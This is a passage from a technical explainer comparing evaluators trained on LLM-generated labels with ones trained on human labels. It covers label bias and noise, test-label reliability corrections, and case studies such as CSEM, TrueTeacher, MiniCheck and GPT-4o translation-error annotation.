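The constant c is larger when the labels are noisier or the evaluator has more to learn. In linear regression it is roughly the number of features times the variance of the noise, so 250 features and a noise variance of 2 give a c of 500. The two evaluators are equally good when c/n = b², which means

n = c/b² = 500/0.25 = 2,000

The evaluator trained on human labels needs more than 2,000 of them to outperform the one trained on unlimited LLM labels. This threshold depends strongly on the bias b. Halving b to 0.25 raises it to 8,000 labels, and doubling b to 1 lowers it to 500.

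For a limited number of LLM labels with the same c, the estimation error adds to the bias, and the correlation is 1/√(1 + b² + c/n):

| Number of labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on LLM labels (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With equal numbers of labels, human labels give a higher correlation in every row. The LLM's only advantage here is price. If a human label costs $1 and an LLM label costs 1 cent, then $1,000 buys either 1,000 human labels and a correlation of 0.82, or 100,000 LLM labels and a correlation of 0.89. With $5,000, the human labels give 0.95 and the LLM labels still give 0.89. The two correlations are equal at a budget of just under $2,000.

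In practice, length is rarely irrelevant to quality, because a longer summary often covers more of the article. If length, v, has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the LLM-trained evaluator's correlation with quality is 0.92 instead of 0.89, because favouring longer summaries now partly favours better ones. The harm also depends on where the developer uses the evaluator. The bias doesn't affect comparisons between outputs of equal length, but a model trained to maximise the evaluator's score could raise it just by writing more.

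Human labels have biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain from paid annotators' working conditions may shift which answers they prefer. Shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference would average out, but a persistent shift in one direction would enter the reward model, even if every annotator worked alone. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect. The same reasoning applies to any habit that annotators share. In the example, if people have a bias of 0.3 towards some other irrelevant feature, the human-trained evaluator levels off at 0.96 and the crossing point rises to 500/(0.25 − 0.09), or 3,125 labels. If their bias is as strong as the LLM's, the human-trained evaluator never catches up.

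The example also assumes that the evaluator can represent quality perfectly and that its estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n. A small encoder that cannot recognise factual errors will be limited whichever labels it is trained on, and the error of a fine-tuned network may not follow the 1/n curve. A developer can check by training on increasingly large subsets of the human labels and measuring how the correlation changes. To estimate b, the developer can collect human and LLM labels for the same few hundred texts and test whether the differences between them grow with length or another suspected feature. A small human sample like this can also help correct the LLM's errors, using methods covered later under tests and corrections.

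### How an evaluator can beat its own labeller

An evaluator trained on LLM labels can agree with people better than the LLM does. Suppose b is 0.5 and the noise in each LLM label has a variance of 1. The correlation of a single label with true quality is then 1/√(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.67. An evaluator trained on a very large number of these labels reaches 0.89, because it has learned almost none of the noise, though it has learned all of the bias.

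A continuous score can also separate texts that received the same number of stars. Suppose two summaries both received four stars. For texts like the first, the labeller gives four stars 80% of the time and five stars 20% of the time. For texts like the second, it gives each score half the time. Training with squared error pulls the evaluator's scores towards the average label for each kind of text, which is 4.2 for the first and 4.5 for the second. This averaging may partly explain why CSEM's evaluator agreed with people better than ChatGPT did, even though ChatGPT had labelled the evaluator's training data.

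Pretraining can help as well, because the evaluator may already represent the text better than its labeller does. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this with photographs labelled by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose labels were 56.6% accurate. A linear classifier trained on those labels, using features from a much better pretrained vision model, reached 64.2%. With true labels it reached 74.9%, so training on the weak labels recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that result.

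*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) derives error bounds for this effect. The bounds assume, roughly, that the student cannot fit the labeller's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. For example, if the encoder has similar representations for good summaries and the labeller has marked a few of them as bad, the encoder would have to misjudge similar summaries to reproduce those mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds other ways the effect can arise in simplified models. A student can compensate for a labeller that fits its own training data too closely. It can also learn the easy features of a task from the labeller and rely on its own pretraining for the hard ones.

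The improvement almost disappears when the labeller's mistakes are easy to copy. In another experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, every prompt included an extra sentence revealing the weak model's answer. The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. A bias towards length is also easy to copy, because almost any encoder can tell a long text from a short one. Smoothing therefore gives little protection against it.

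### Noise in the test labels

Errors in the test labels do a different kind of damage, because they lower the measured correlation of every evaluator, including a perfect one. Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, published a correction for this in 1904. For an evaluator that always gives the same text the same score, it is

measured correlation = true correlation × √R

R, the reliability of the human labels, is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate, equally sized groups of people who rate the same items. A perfect evaluator has a true correlation of 1, so the highest correlation we can expect from any evaluator is √R. The formula is for Pearson's r. It holds only roughly for rho, and tau has to be converted first.

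*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's estimates of how safe streets look in photographs and people's average ratings. The ratings were noisy enough that √R was only 0.737. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives a corrected correlation of 0.355, so noise explains some but far from all of the poor result.

Extra ratings for each item raise the limit. If a single person's ratings have reliability R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k people:

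R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

In the street study the limit rises from 0.366 with one rating per photograph to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

Noise in the test labels lowers the correlations of an LLM-trained and a human-trained evaluator by the same factor, √R, so it doesn't change which is better, but it makes the difference harder to detect. When √R is 0.737, true correlations of 0.95 and 0.89 shrink to 0.70 and 0.66.

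Spearman–Brown assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that people disagree equally about all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions and estimates the limit directly from the individual ratings:

limit = √((V − N)/V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N is the part of V due to noise, calculated by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by its number of ratings, then averaging over the items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. As a check, the square of the limit should match the correlation between two halves of the same panel. The match was close on one set of speech clips (0.798 against 0.801) and less close on another (0.258 against 0.297).

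Cumlin also used the limit to find where a speech-quality model was really failing. The model's correlation with listeners was 0.873 on all recordings, against a limit of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392. Listeners were also less consistent on these recordings, but the limit fell only to 0.701, so most of the drop came from the model.

These corrections depend on annotators making independent errors. Errors in SummEval, the set of 1,600 rated summaries, are not independent, because its three experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores in the second. Krippendorff's alpha among them rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that increase probably came from fixing real mistakes and some from conformity, which makes labels look more reliable than they are.

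High reliability also does not guarantee that the labels measure quality. Five crowdworkers rated the same SummEval summaries as the experts, and *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with both groups. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Both panels were reliable, with an R of about 0.8 for coherence. Yet the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the Qwen model did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

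The crowd's ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. An evaluator that reproduced the crowd's average ratings perfectly would have a correlation below 0.1 with the experts' ratings. A comparison of "human" and LLM labels on SummEval could therefore favor either kind, depending on which people supplied the human labels. The cause of the disagreement between the crowd and the experts is unknown, and Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right.

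### The human ceiling

Researchers often compare an evaluator's agreement with human ratings to the human ceiling, which is one person's agreement with other people on the same items. The name is misleading because an evaluator can exceed this ceiling without being especially good. The ratings used for comparison are noisy in both cases, but a person's own rating adds noise of a kind that a trained evaluator's score doesn't have.

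If individual people's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, two people's ratings will have a correlation of 0.50, and one person's ratings will have a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three others. The LLM-trained evaluator in the constructed example, whose true correlation is 0.89, would reach 0.63 with one person and 0.77 with the average of three. Both figures are well above the human ceiling, even though the evaluator still overrates long texts.

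*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) measures the difference between the two limits. Eighty people rated the fluency of second-language speakers. A single rater's agreement with the average of all 80 was 0.62, but a perfect scorer could have reached about 0.99.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images that an automatic judge had also scored. The judge's weighted kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.53. Against the majority vote of the four, the judge's kappa rose to 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. Much of that increase comes from the vote, which cancels individual errors. Correlations with averaged scores give a fairer comparison. The judge's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.70,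 while each person's correlation with the average of the other three ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. The judge's average included one more person, but by the Spearman–Brown formula this raises the correlation by only about 3%. The judge was therefore at least as useful as another annotator would have been.

A trained model can also agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes, each with the same tendencies and a large random component. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. Giving the annotators different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise between them. The lead disappeared when the annotators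 were consistent and used information that the model lacked. This is likely to be the case when a small encoder learns from experts' labels of technical answers.

### When people disagree about the labels

An average over a whole test set can hide which items the agreement comes from. To examine this, *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted items by how much people agreed about them. It used expert ratings from SummEval, human preferences between chatbot answers from MT-Bench, and two large sets, SNLI and MNLI, in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LLMs including Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 labelled the same data. For most of the models, the researchers drew 20 labels per item and took the majority or the median.

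On one half of MNLI, Sonnet's labels look as good as a person's until the items are separated:

| Agreement among the five people | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between Sonnet's majority and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

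Sonnet appears to beat people on ambiguous items but does worse than they do on clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues found that a labeller that answered at random also appeared to beat people on ambiguous items. If two people disagree about an item, a third label cannot lower the agreement, and it will sometimes match one of them by chance. Even random labels can therefore look competitive on a test set with many disputed items.

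The human figure of 1.00 for the clear items overstates how much people agree, because the researchers chose items that all five people had labelled the same way, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. It is more informative that Sonnet labelled 11% of these items differently from the five people. Its answers hardly ever changed between runs (alpha 0.97), so asking again would not have removed the mistakes.

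The label errors that harm an evaluator are those it can predict from the text. Elangovan and colleagues call reproducible errors systematic, but a mistake that Sonnet repeats on one sentence pair acts as random noise in training, and mostly averages out, if it follows no pattern across pairs. Finding the harmful errors requires comparing LLM and human labels across texts with different features, rather than running the LLM repeatedly on the same text.

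SummEval also shows how much the choice of coefficient matters. On the 12% of summaries whose coherence all three experts rated identically, Mistral's alpha with the experts was lower than over all summaries (0.35 against 0.49), but its Spearman's rho was higher (0.62 against 0.56). This is probably because people agree most often on ratings of 1 and 5, and Mistral never gave a 1 and very rarely gave a 5. Using a narrower range of ratings lowers alpha but has little effect on how the summaries are ranked.

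To catch such differences, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for clear and disputed items, using more than one coefficient, and plotting the ratings. For subjective tasks, they also propose a measure that groups items by their median human rating and compares the distributions of human and LLM ratings within each group. This avoids treating one rating as the only right answer, but it can miss large errors on individual items.

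### When the same people label the training and test sets

An evaluator trained on human labels has an unfair advantage when the same annotators also label the test set, which usually happens when an experimenter randomly splits one set of human labels into training and test sets.

Extending the constructed example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the annotators have a bias of 0.5 towards formal wording, the LLM has a bias of 0.5 towards length, and the two features are unrelated to each other and to quality. With unlimited training labels, each evaluator has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, so neither is better. But if the same annotators also label the test set, then, ignoring noise, the human-trained evaluator has a correlation of 1.00 with the test labels and the LLM-trained one has 0.80. If the test labels come from people with a bias of 0.5 towards a third unrelated feature,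 both evaluators score 0.80.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated data so that they would know the correct labels. They corrupted the labels as a human annotator might, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them and tested it on another 1,000, once with the corrupted labels and once with the correct ones. When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its score on the corrupted labels suggested, because many of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When the annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low levels of annotator agreement its score on the corrupted labels overstated its accuracy.

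The simulated scores could be inflated even when the kappa between annotators was above 0.8, if the features were only weakly related to the correct labels. Researchers often treat a kappa of 0.8 as proof of good data and accept anything above 0.67. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's label should not help to predict the other's. If it does help, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. A small sample may not reveal such a pattern even when it exists.

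Test labels from new annotators remove the advantage only if those annotators have different habits. People recruited from the same crowdwork site and given the same instructions may share many habits. Some preferences may be common to nearly everyone, and an evaluator meant to predict what people like should learn them. If the evaluator is meant to measure factual accuracy, those preferences are still errors, and labels from new annotators who share them would not reveal the problem.

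## Summarisation metrics trained on ChatGPT ratings

Wang and colleagues' work on CSEM (Customized Sequence Evaluation Metric), first posted in 2023 and later revised, directly compares human labels and LLM labels as training data for summarisation metrics. It has the flaw just described, because the people who rated the human training set also rated the test set. The LLM labels came from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Later LLMs agree with people better, so CSEM's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful because they vary the labeller, the kind of label and the training loss separately.

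### How CSEM builds an evaluator

CSEM uses no human ratings in training. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 news articles from the training set of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of articles with short human-written summaries. They trained a summarisation model and sampled five summaries of each article from different checkpoints. For each article, they then picked one summary at random from these five and the human-written one. This gave them 15,000 article-summary pairs, with summaries of varied quality.

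ChatGPT gave each summary one to five stars for a single quality, such as coherence. The prompt defined the quality in a sentence or two. It included no rated examples, because those might pass on their raters' biases. In the reference-based version of CSEM, the prompt also included the reference summary.

The evaluator is a RoBERTa encoder with 125 million parameters (CSEM-base) or 355 million (CSEM-large). Its design follows COMET. The encoder turns the summary, the article and the reference into separate vectors, s, a and r, and a small network receives

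[s; r; s⊙a; s⊙r; |s − a|; |s − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying numbers in matching positions. The products and differences indicate how close the summary is to the article and to the reference. The network outputs one number, and training minimises its squared error against the star rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trained a separate evaluator for each quality, and the one for fluency does not take the article as input.

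They chose 15,000 labels after trying between 5,000 and 25,000 and finding that each increase helped less than the one before. They measured the improvement by the evaluator's agreement with ChatGPT on held-out texts, so the evaluator may need a different number of labels to agree with people.

### The SummEval test set

The main test of CSEM was SummEval, the set of 1,600 rated summaries. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected them from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019, all run on CNN/DailyMail articles. People rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

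- Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organised whole.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the article.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance is the selection of important content.

The three experts on the panel had all written about summarisation, two of them in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

Some of the four qualities test an evaluator better than others. Systems of that period copied much of their wording from the article and made few factual errors, so 11 of the 16 averaged above 4.8 for consistency, leaving little difference for an evaluator to detect. Coherence averages ranged from 2.28 to 4.18, so coherence can better distinguish a good evaluator from a bad one.

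The experts did not agree perfectly about coherence either. Narayanan calculated a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between one expert's coherence ratings and the average of the other two experts' ratings, and 0.60 for relevance. The experts saw each other's scores in a second round of rating, which probably inflated both figures.

SummEval's summaries are also old. *References Matter* (2025) cites earlier findings that metrics often agree less with people when the outputs are good. In its own ratings, summaries by recent LLMs usually scored higher than human-written ones. A metric that does well on SummEval may therefore do worse on the summaries developers now need to compare.

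### Human labels against ChatGPT labels

For a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues split SummEval into 1,000 summaries for training and the remaining 600 for testing. They trained BLEURT and COMET on the human ratings of the 1,000 summaries, and CSEM-large on 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 ChatGPT ratings of other summaries. They then measured each evaluator's Kendall and Spearman correlations with the human coherence ratings.

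With similar numbers of labels, the human labels produced better evaluators than the LLM labels. Wang and colleagues comment only on that comparison, and they show the correlations only in a chart. They add that "human-labeled data can be scaled more easily", but they almost certainly meant LLM-labelled data.

The result fits the expectation that human labels are more useful per example, but the two training sets also contained different kinds of summaries. The human-labelled summaries came from SummEval itself, so they resembled the test summaries in style and typical mistakes, while CSEM's training summaries came from a different summarisation model and different articles. Some SummEval articles probably appeared in both training and testing. Each article has 16 summaries, and 1,000 is not a multiple of 16, so a split at exactly 1,000 summaries must divide at least one article's summaries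 between the two.

The shared panel gave the human-trained evaluators a further advantage. BLEURT also uses a different encoder and architecture. The test covered only one quality on one data set, so it cannot show whether human labels would have the same advantage for relevance or on longer documents.

A fairer test would have isolated the effect of the labeller by training CSEM-large once on the human ratings of the 1,000 summaries and once on ChatGPT's ratings of the same summaries. This would have needed almost no new labelling, because Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, had already asked ChatGPT to rate the SummEval summaries, using the same kind of prompt as CSEM. Without those two runs, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer who has 1,000 human ratings of the systems to be tested should prefer them to 1,000 ChatGPT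 ratings of other outputs.

### CSEM compared with ChatGPT

On the full SummEval set, the CSEM evaluators' scores correlated with human ratings about as well as ChatGPT's did. The table compares ChatGPT's ratings with CSEM-large's scores, both produced with access to the reference. Each correlation was computed across the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged over the 100 articles.

| Quality | Spearman's rho, ChatGPT | Spearman's rho, CSEM-large | Kendall's tau, ChatGPT | Kendall's tau, CSEM-large |
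|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.474 | 0.529 | 0.407 | 0.386 |
| Relevance | 0.430 | 0.497 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| Consistency | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.382 |
| Fluency | 0.339 | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.275 |
| Average | 0.411 | 0.442 | 0.370 | 0.352 |

CSEM-large leads on average by Spearman's rho but trails by Kendall's tau. It leads by both only on consistency. It does far better than ROUGE-1, which has an average rho of 0.192. It also beats BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the summary, which reaches 0.385 after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail.

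In discussing these results, Wang and colleagues give CSEM-large's rho for relevance as 0.529 and ChatGPT's as 0.512. In their table, both numbers are for coherence, and 0.512 is CSEM-base's. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because CSEM-large's rho for relevance is still higher than ChatGPT's, at 0.497 against 0.430.

The gap of 0.031 in average rho is small, and Wang and colleagues report no confidence interval or significance test for it. They took ChatGPT's figures from Wang, Liang and colleagues, and say that study used the same model version that labelled CSEM's data. But the study first appeared in March 2023, and the ChatGPT snapshot used for labelling dates from June, so the two versions may differ slightly.

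The lead over ChatGPT in rho also depends on the reference. Without it, average rho falls to 0.389 for CSEM-large and 0.399 for CSEM-base, both below ChatGPT's 0.417. The reference improved the trained evaluators' results considerably but not ChatGPT's. This is surprising because the CNN/DailyMail references are not very good summaries. The SummEval experts gave them an average of only 3.26 for coherence, partly because many are bullet points run together. They may still help a small encoder identify which parts of a long article matter.

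Ties may explain why rho and tau-b disagree. ChatGPT could give the 16 summaries of an article only five different star ratings, so at least 18 of the 120 pairs must tie, and the real number is probably much higher. CSEM's scores are continuous and rarely tie. Coarse scores can raise tau-b relative to rho, which fits the ratios in this data. ChatGPT's average tau is 90% of its rho, compared with about 80% for CSEM-large and 78% to 79% for ROUGE-1 and the fine-tuned BARTScore. When Wang, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for scores from 0 to 100 without a reference, the ratio was still 89%, perhaps because it tended to give round numbers.

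### Changing the labeller

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three other labellers. These are the results for coherence:

| Labeller | Labeller's own rho | Evaluator's rho | Labeller's own tau | Evaluator's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.474 | 0.529 | 0.407 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.443 | 0.421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.441 | 0.468 | 0.362 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.413 | 0.432 |

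The best labeller produced the evaluator with the highest rho, but the evaluators differed less than one would expect from a simple ranking of the labellers. Qwen agreed with people slightly better than ChatGPT did, but the evaluator trained on Qwen's labels had a lower rho (0.490 against 0.529). So even on one test set, a labeller's agreement with people was an imperfect guide to the quality of the training data.

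When GPT-4 provided the labels, the evaluator no longer clearly outperformed its labeller. On relevance, the evaluator reached a rho of 0.540, compared with 0.563 for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa limited the evaluator's performance and suggest trying stronger encoders. If they are right, better labellers will help small evaluators less and less unless the encoders also improve.

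These results also weaken the idea that ties explain the reversal in the main table. GPT-4 gave stars as well, but its tau for coherence is only 78% of its rho. The evaluator trained on Qwen's labels returns continuous scores, and its ratio is 88%. Ties probably contribute to the reversal but cannot account for all of it. Rounding CSEM-large's scores to five levels and recalculating both coefficients would show how much of the reversal ties cause.

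CSEM had a lower average rho when trained on ratings from both ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, than when trained on ChatGPT ratings alone (0.397 compared with 0.442). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the two models used the star scale differently. Putting each model's ratings on a common scale before combining them would test this. Another possible cause is that text-davinci-003's ratings were worse.

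### Changing the labels and the loss

CSEM-large also did better when Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the star rating as a number, using squared error, than when they treated the five star levels as separate classes. Its rho with human coherence ratings was 0.529 with squared error and 0.499 with classification. A classification loss ignores the order of the levels, so it treats confusing one star with five as no worse than confusing four with five. The squared-error version also agreed more closely with ChatGPT, with a rho of 0.743 against 0.668. Both versions agreed with ChatGPT much more than with people.

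Star ratings were better training data than comparisons in which ChatGPT picked the better of two summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to comparisons lacking an absolute scale, but that can't fully explain the comparison-trained evaluator's lower correlation on SummEval, where it only has to order summaries of the same article. A simpler explanation is that one comparison carries less information than two star ratings. The comparison-trained evaluator did well at reranking (choosing the best of several candidate outputs).

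Training on star ratings also worked better than training on scores from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may rate less accurately on the finer scale, as earlier translation research found, or that five levels may be easier for a small model to learn. The second explanation fits the SummEval results better, because ChatGPT agreed with people about equally well on either scale, with average rhos of 0.417 for stars and 0.425 for the finer scale when it saw no reference.

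### Beyond summaries

CSEM also worked on chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues trained it on ChatGPT's ratings for 15,000 inputs from HelpSteer2, a data set in which people rate answers on five dimensions. CSEM-large's scores had a rho of 0.503 with the average of the human ratings, and ChatGPT's had 0.487. ChatGPT was slightly ahead on Kendall's tau, with 0.424 against CSEM-large's 0.414. Three open reward models with far more parameters had rhos of 0.332 to 0.391, but CSEM had the advantage of being trained on inputs from the same data set as the test.

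Averaging the five dimensions makes this a loose test of quality, because two of them are complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2's training set also has human ratings, so Wang and colleagues could have trained a second copy of CSEM on those and compared the two copies. That would have been a better comparison of human and LLM labels than the one on SummEval.

A more practical test used evaluators as rewards for training a German-to-English translation model. People rated the model's translations of 200 sentences from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.76 before this training, 3.83 with CSEM as the reward, 3.87 with ChatGPT itself, and 3.75 and 3.78 with two versions of COMET, which learned from human judgements. The evaluator trained on ChatGPT labels was therefore at least a reasonable substitute for one trained on human labels. However, the differences are small for 200 sentences, and CSEM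 had an advantage this time because its training sentences came from the same translation data set.

### Evaluators of factual consistency

The evidence for LLM labels is stronger for a narrower task, deciding whether a summary agrees with its source. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (*TrueTeacher*, 2023) fine-tuned five summarisation models of different sizes, so that their mistakes would vary, and used them to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google LLM with 540 billion parameters, labelled about 1.4 million of the summaries as consistent or inconsistent. Gekhman and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these labels and on ANLI, a set of text pairs that humans labelled for whether one text follows from the other.

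The evaluator was tested on five sets of human-labelled summaries using ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50. T5 trained only on ANLI averaged 82.7. T5 trained on both ANLI and the summaries that FLAN-PaLM labelled averaged 87.8, compared with 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM, which is about 50 times larger.

In a smaller experiment, T5 scored 85.2 when trained on only 100,000 LLM labels and no ANLI data, compared with 82.0 when trained only on ANLI, which has human labels for a related task. Gekhman and colleagues did not train T5 on human labels of the same summaries, so the experiment does not directly compare LLM labels with human ones.

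TrueTeacher separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the texts. Falsesum, an older method, makes inconsistent summaries by altering human-written ones. T5 trained on ANLI and Falsesum's data scored 80.8. Replacing Falsesum's labels with FLAN-PaLM's raised the score to 85.3. Replacing Falsesum's summaries with TrueTeacher's model-written ones, with enough labels flipped at random to match Falsesum's error rate, raised it to 85.5. The full TrueTeacher method scored 86.4. Realistic summaries therefore helped about as much as better labels, which is another reason to doubt that CSEM's head-to-head test measured only the effect of the labeller.

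Ten researchers checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels and agreed with 89: 49 of the 50 "inconsistent" labels and 40 of the 50 "consistent" ones. FLAN-PaLM's errors were therefore mostly inconsistent summaries that it labelled "consistent". About two thirds of the full data set has the "consistent" label, so the overall accuracy of the labels is closer to 86%. Gekhman and colleagues also filtered out doubtful labels, which made the remaining labels more accurate but did not improve the evaluator.

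An LLM can also write training examples whose labels are known in advance, as *MiniCheck* (2024) describes. GPT-4 is given a fact, such as "Ana's sister won the race", and writes two sentences that support it only together, such as "Ruth is Ana's sister" and "Ruth won the race". It then writes one document containing both sentences and another that omits one of them. The first document supports the fact and the second usually does not. GPT-4 checks this before the example is added to the training set.

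MiniCheck is a 770-million-parameter model trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI. On ten sets of human-labelled claims, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The same base model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples reached 61.4%. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) reports that removing the synthetic examples from MiniCheck's training lowered its performance by 14.8 points.

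### Newer labellers

Nobody appears to have repeated CSEM's head-to-head test with a 2025 or 2026 LLM as the labeller, but researchers still train evaluation models on LLM labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter encoder on an LLM's verdicts, and it reproduced such verdicts as well as prompted models up to about 70 times its size. It also beat a generative model with nearly three times as many parameters that was trained on the same labels with equal computing power.

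Small fact-checkers have also performed about as well as larger prompted models. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck trained on 35,000 examples that Llama-3.1-405B generated. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists this model's score as 77.4% on a later version of the MiniCheck benchmark, close to Qwen3-32B (77.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%). Neither of those two larger models is a leading model at the end of 2026, so the comparison does not show how close a small checker would come to a current leading model.

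The labels seem to have improved. For *InFi-Check* (2026), experts agreed that the claimed hallucination was valid in 95 of 100 automatically generated training examples. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini labelled the training data for detectors of factual errors. Its labels matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It missed only 0.46% of the answers that people had marked wrong, so nearly all its disagreements with them were correct answers that it marked wrong. FLAN-PaLM had mostly made the opposite mistake, marking incorrect text as correct.

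High agreement on one data set may not carry over to another. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares labels from seven LLM judges and several simpler methods with human labels for 900 question-and-answer pairs. The automatic labels agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. One cause was the definition of a hallucination. Methods that checked whether the reference supported an answer often rejected true answers that went beyond the reference, so an evaluator trained on such labels could learn to penalise correct detail.

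## Translation metrics trained on LLM error annotations

In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) trained one copy of COMET on errors that human experts had marked and another on errors that GPT-4o had marked. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the labeller than CSEM's head-to-head test, which also changed the texts. The copy trained on human labels scored higher on five of the six overall correlations, but the copy trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on poor translations.

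### From marked errors to a score

Under MQM, a major error usually costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1. Suppose a system translates the French sentence "Le médecin a vu trois patients hier" as "The doctor has seen four patients yesterday":

| Marked words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| four | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| has seen | Fluency | Minor | 1 |

The translation scores 6 points, and a translation without errors scores 0. Evaluators usually learn only the total, not the marked words.

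Most of the score depends on severity, and annotators can reasonably disagree about it. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran illustrate MQM with a Chinese sentence about the person in charge of a project, which a system translated as "She is responsible for this project." They count this as a major accuracy error and deduct 5 points. An annotator who thought few readers would be misled could call it minor and deduct 1.

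### GPT-4o as an annotator

The translations and human annotations came from the WMT campaigns of 2022 and 2023. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran tried the first version of the prompt on Chinese-to-English translations with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The LLM had to act as a professional translator and list up to five errors, each with a type and a severity of major or minor.

All three LLMs marked more errors than people did. GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment (a sentence or short passage scored as one unit), while people marked 1.59 on the same segments. GPT-4o also rated about 40% of its errors as major, compared with about 21% for people. Most of the extra errors were real but slight. For example, GPT-4o marked "working" as a major error in "The battery is working", a translation of a Chinese sentence that said a battery was in use.

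The final prompt defined each error type and included two annotated translations as examples. One example contained an omission, an error type that GPT-4o had not reported without an example. The prompt also replaced the two severity labels with a scale from 1 to 5. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran then counted errors of severity 4 and 5 as major and those of severity 3 as minor, and discarded the rest.

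Discarding the weakest errors reduced GPT-4o's error count from about 2.7 to 1.4 per segment, slightly below the human count. It also slightly raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores, from 0.492 to 0.504 for Pearson and from 0.376 to 0.404 for Spearman. But a translation with two slight flaws now received the same label as a perfect one, so the evaluator could no longer learn that difference from the labels.

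### Two copies of COMET

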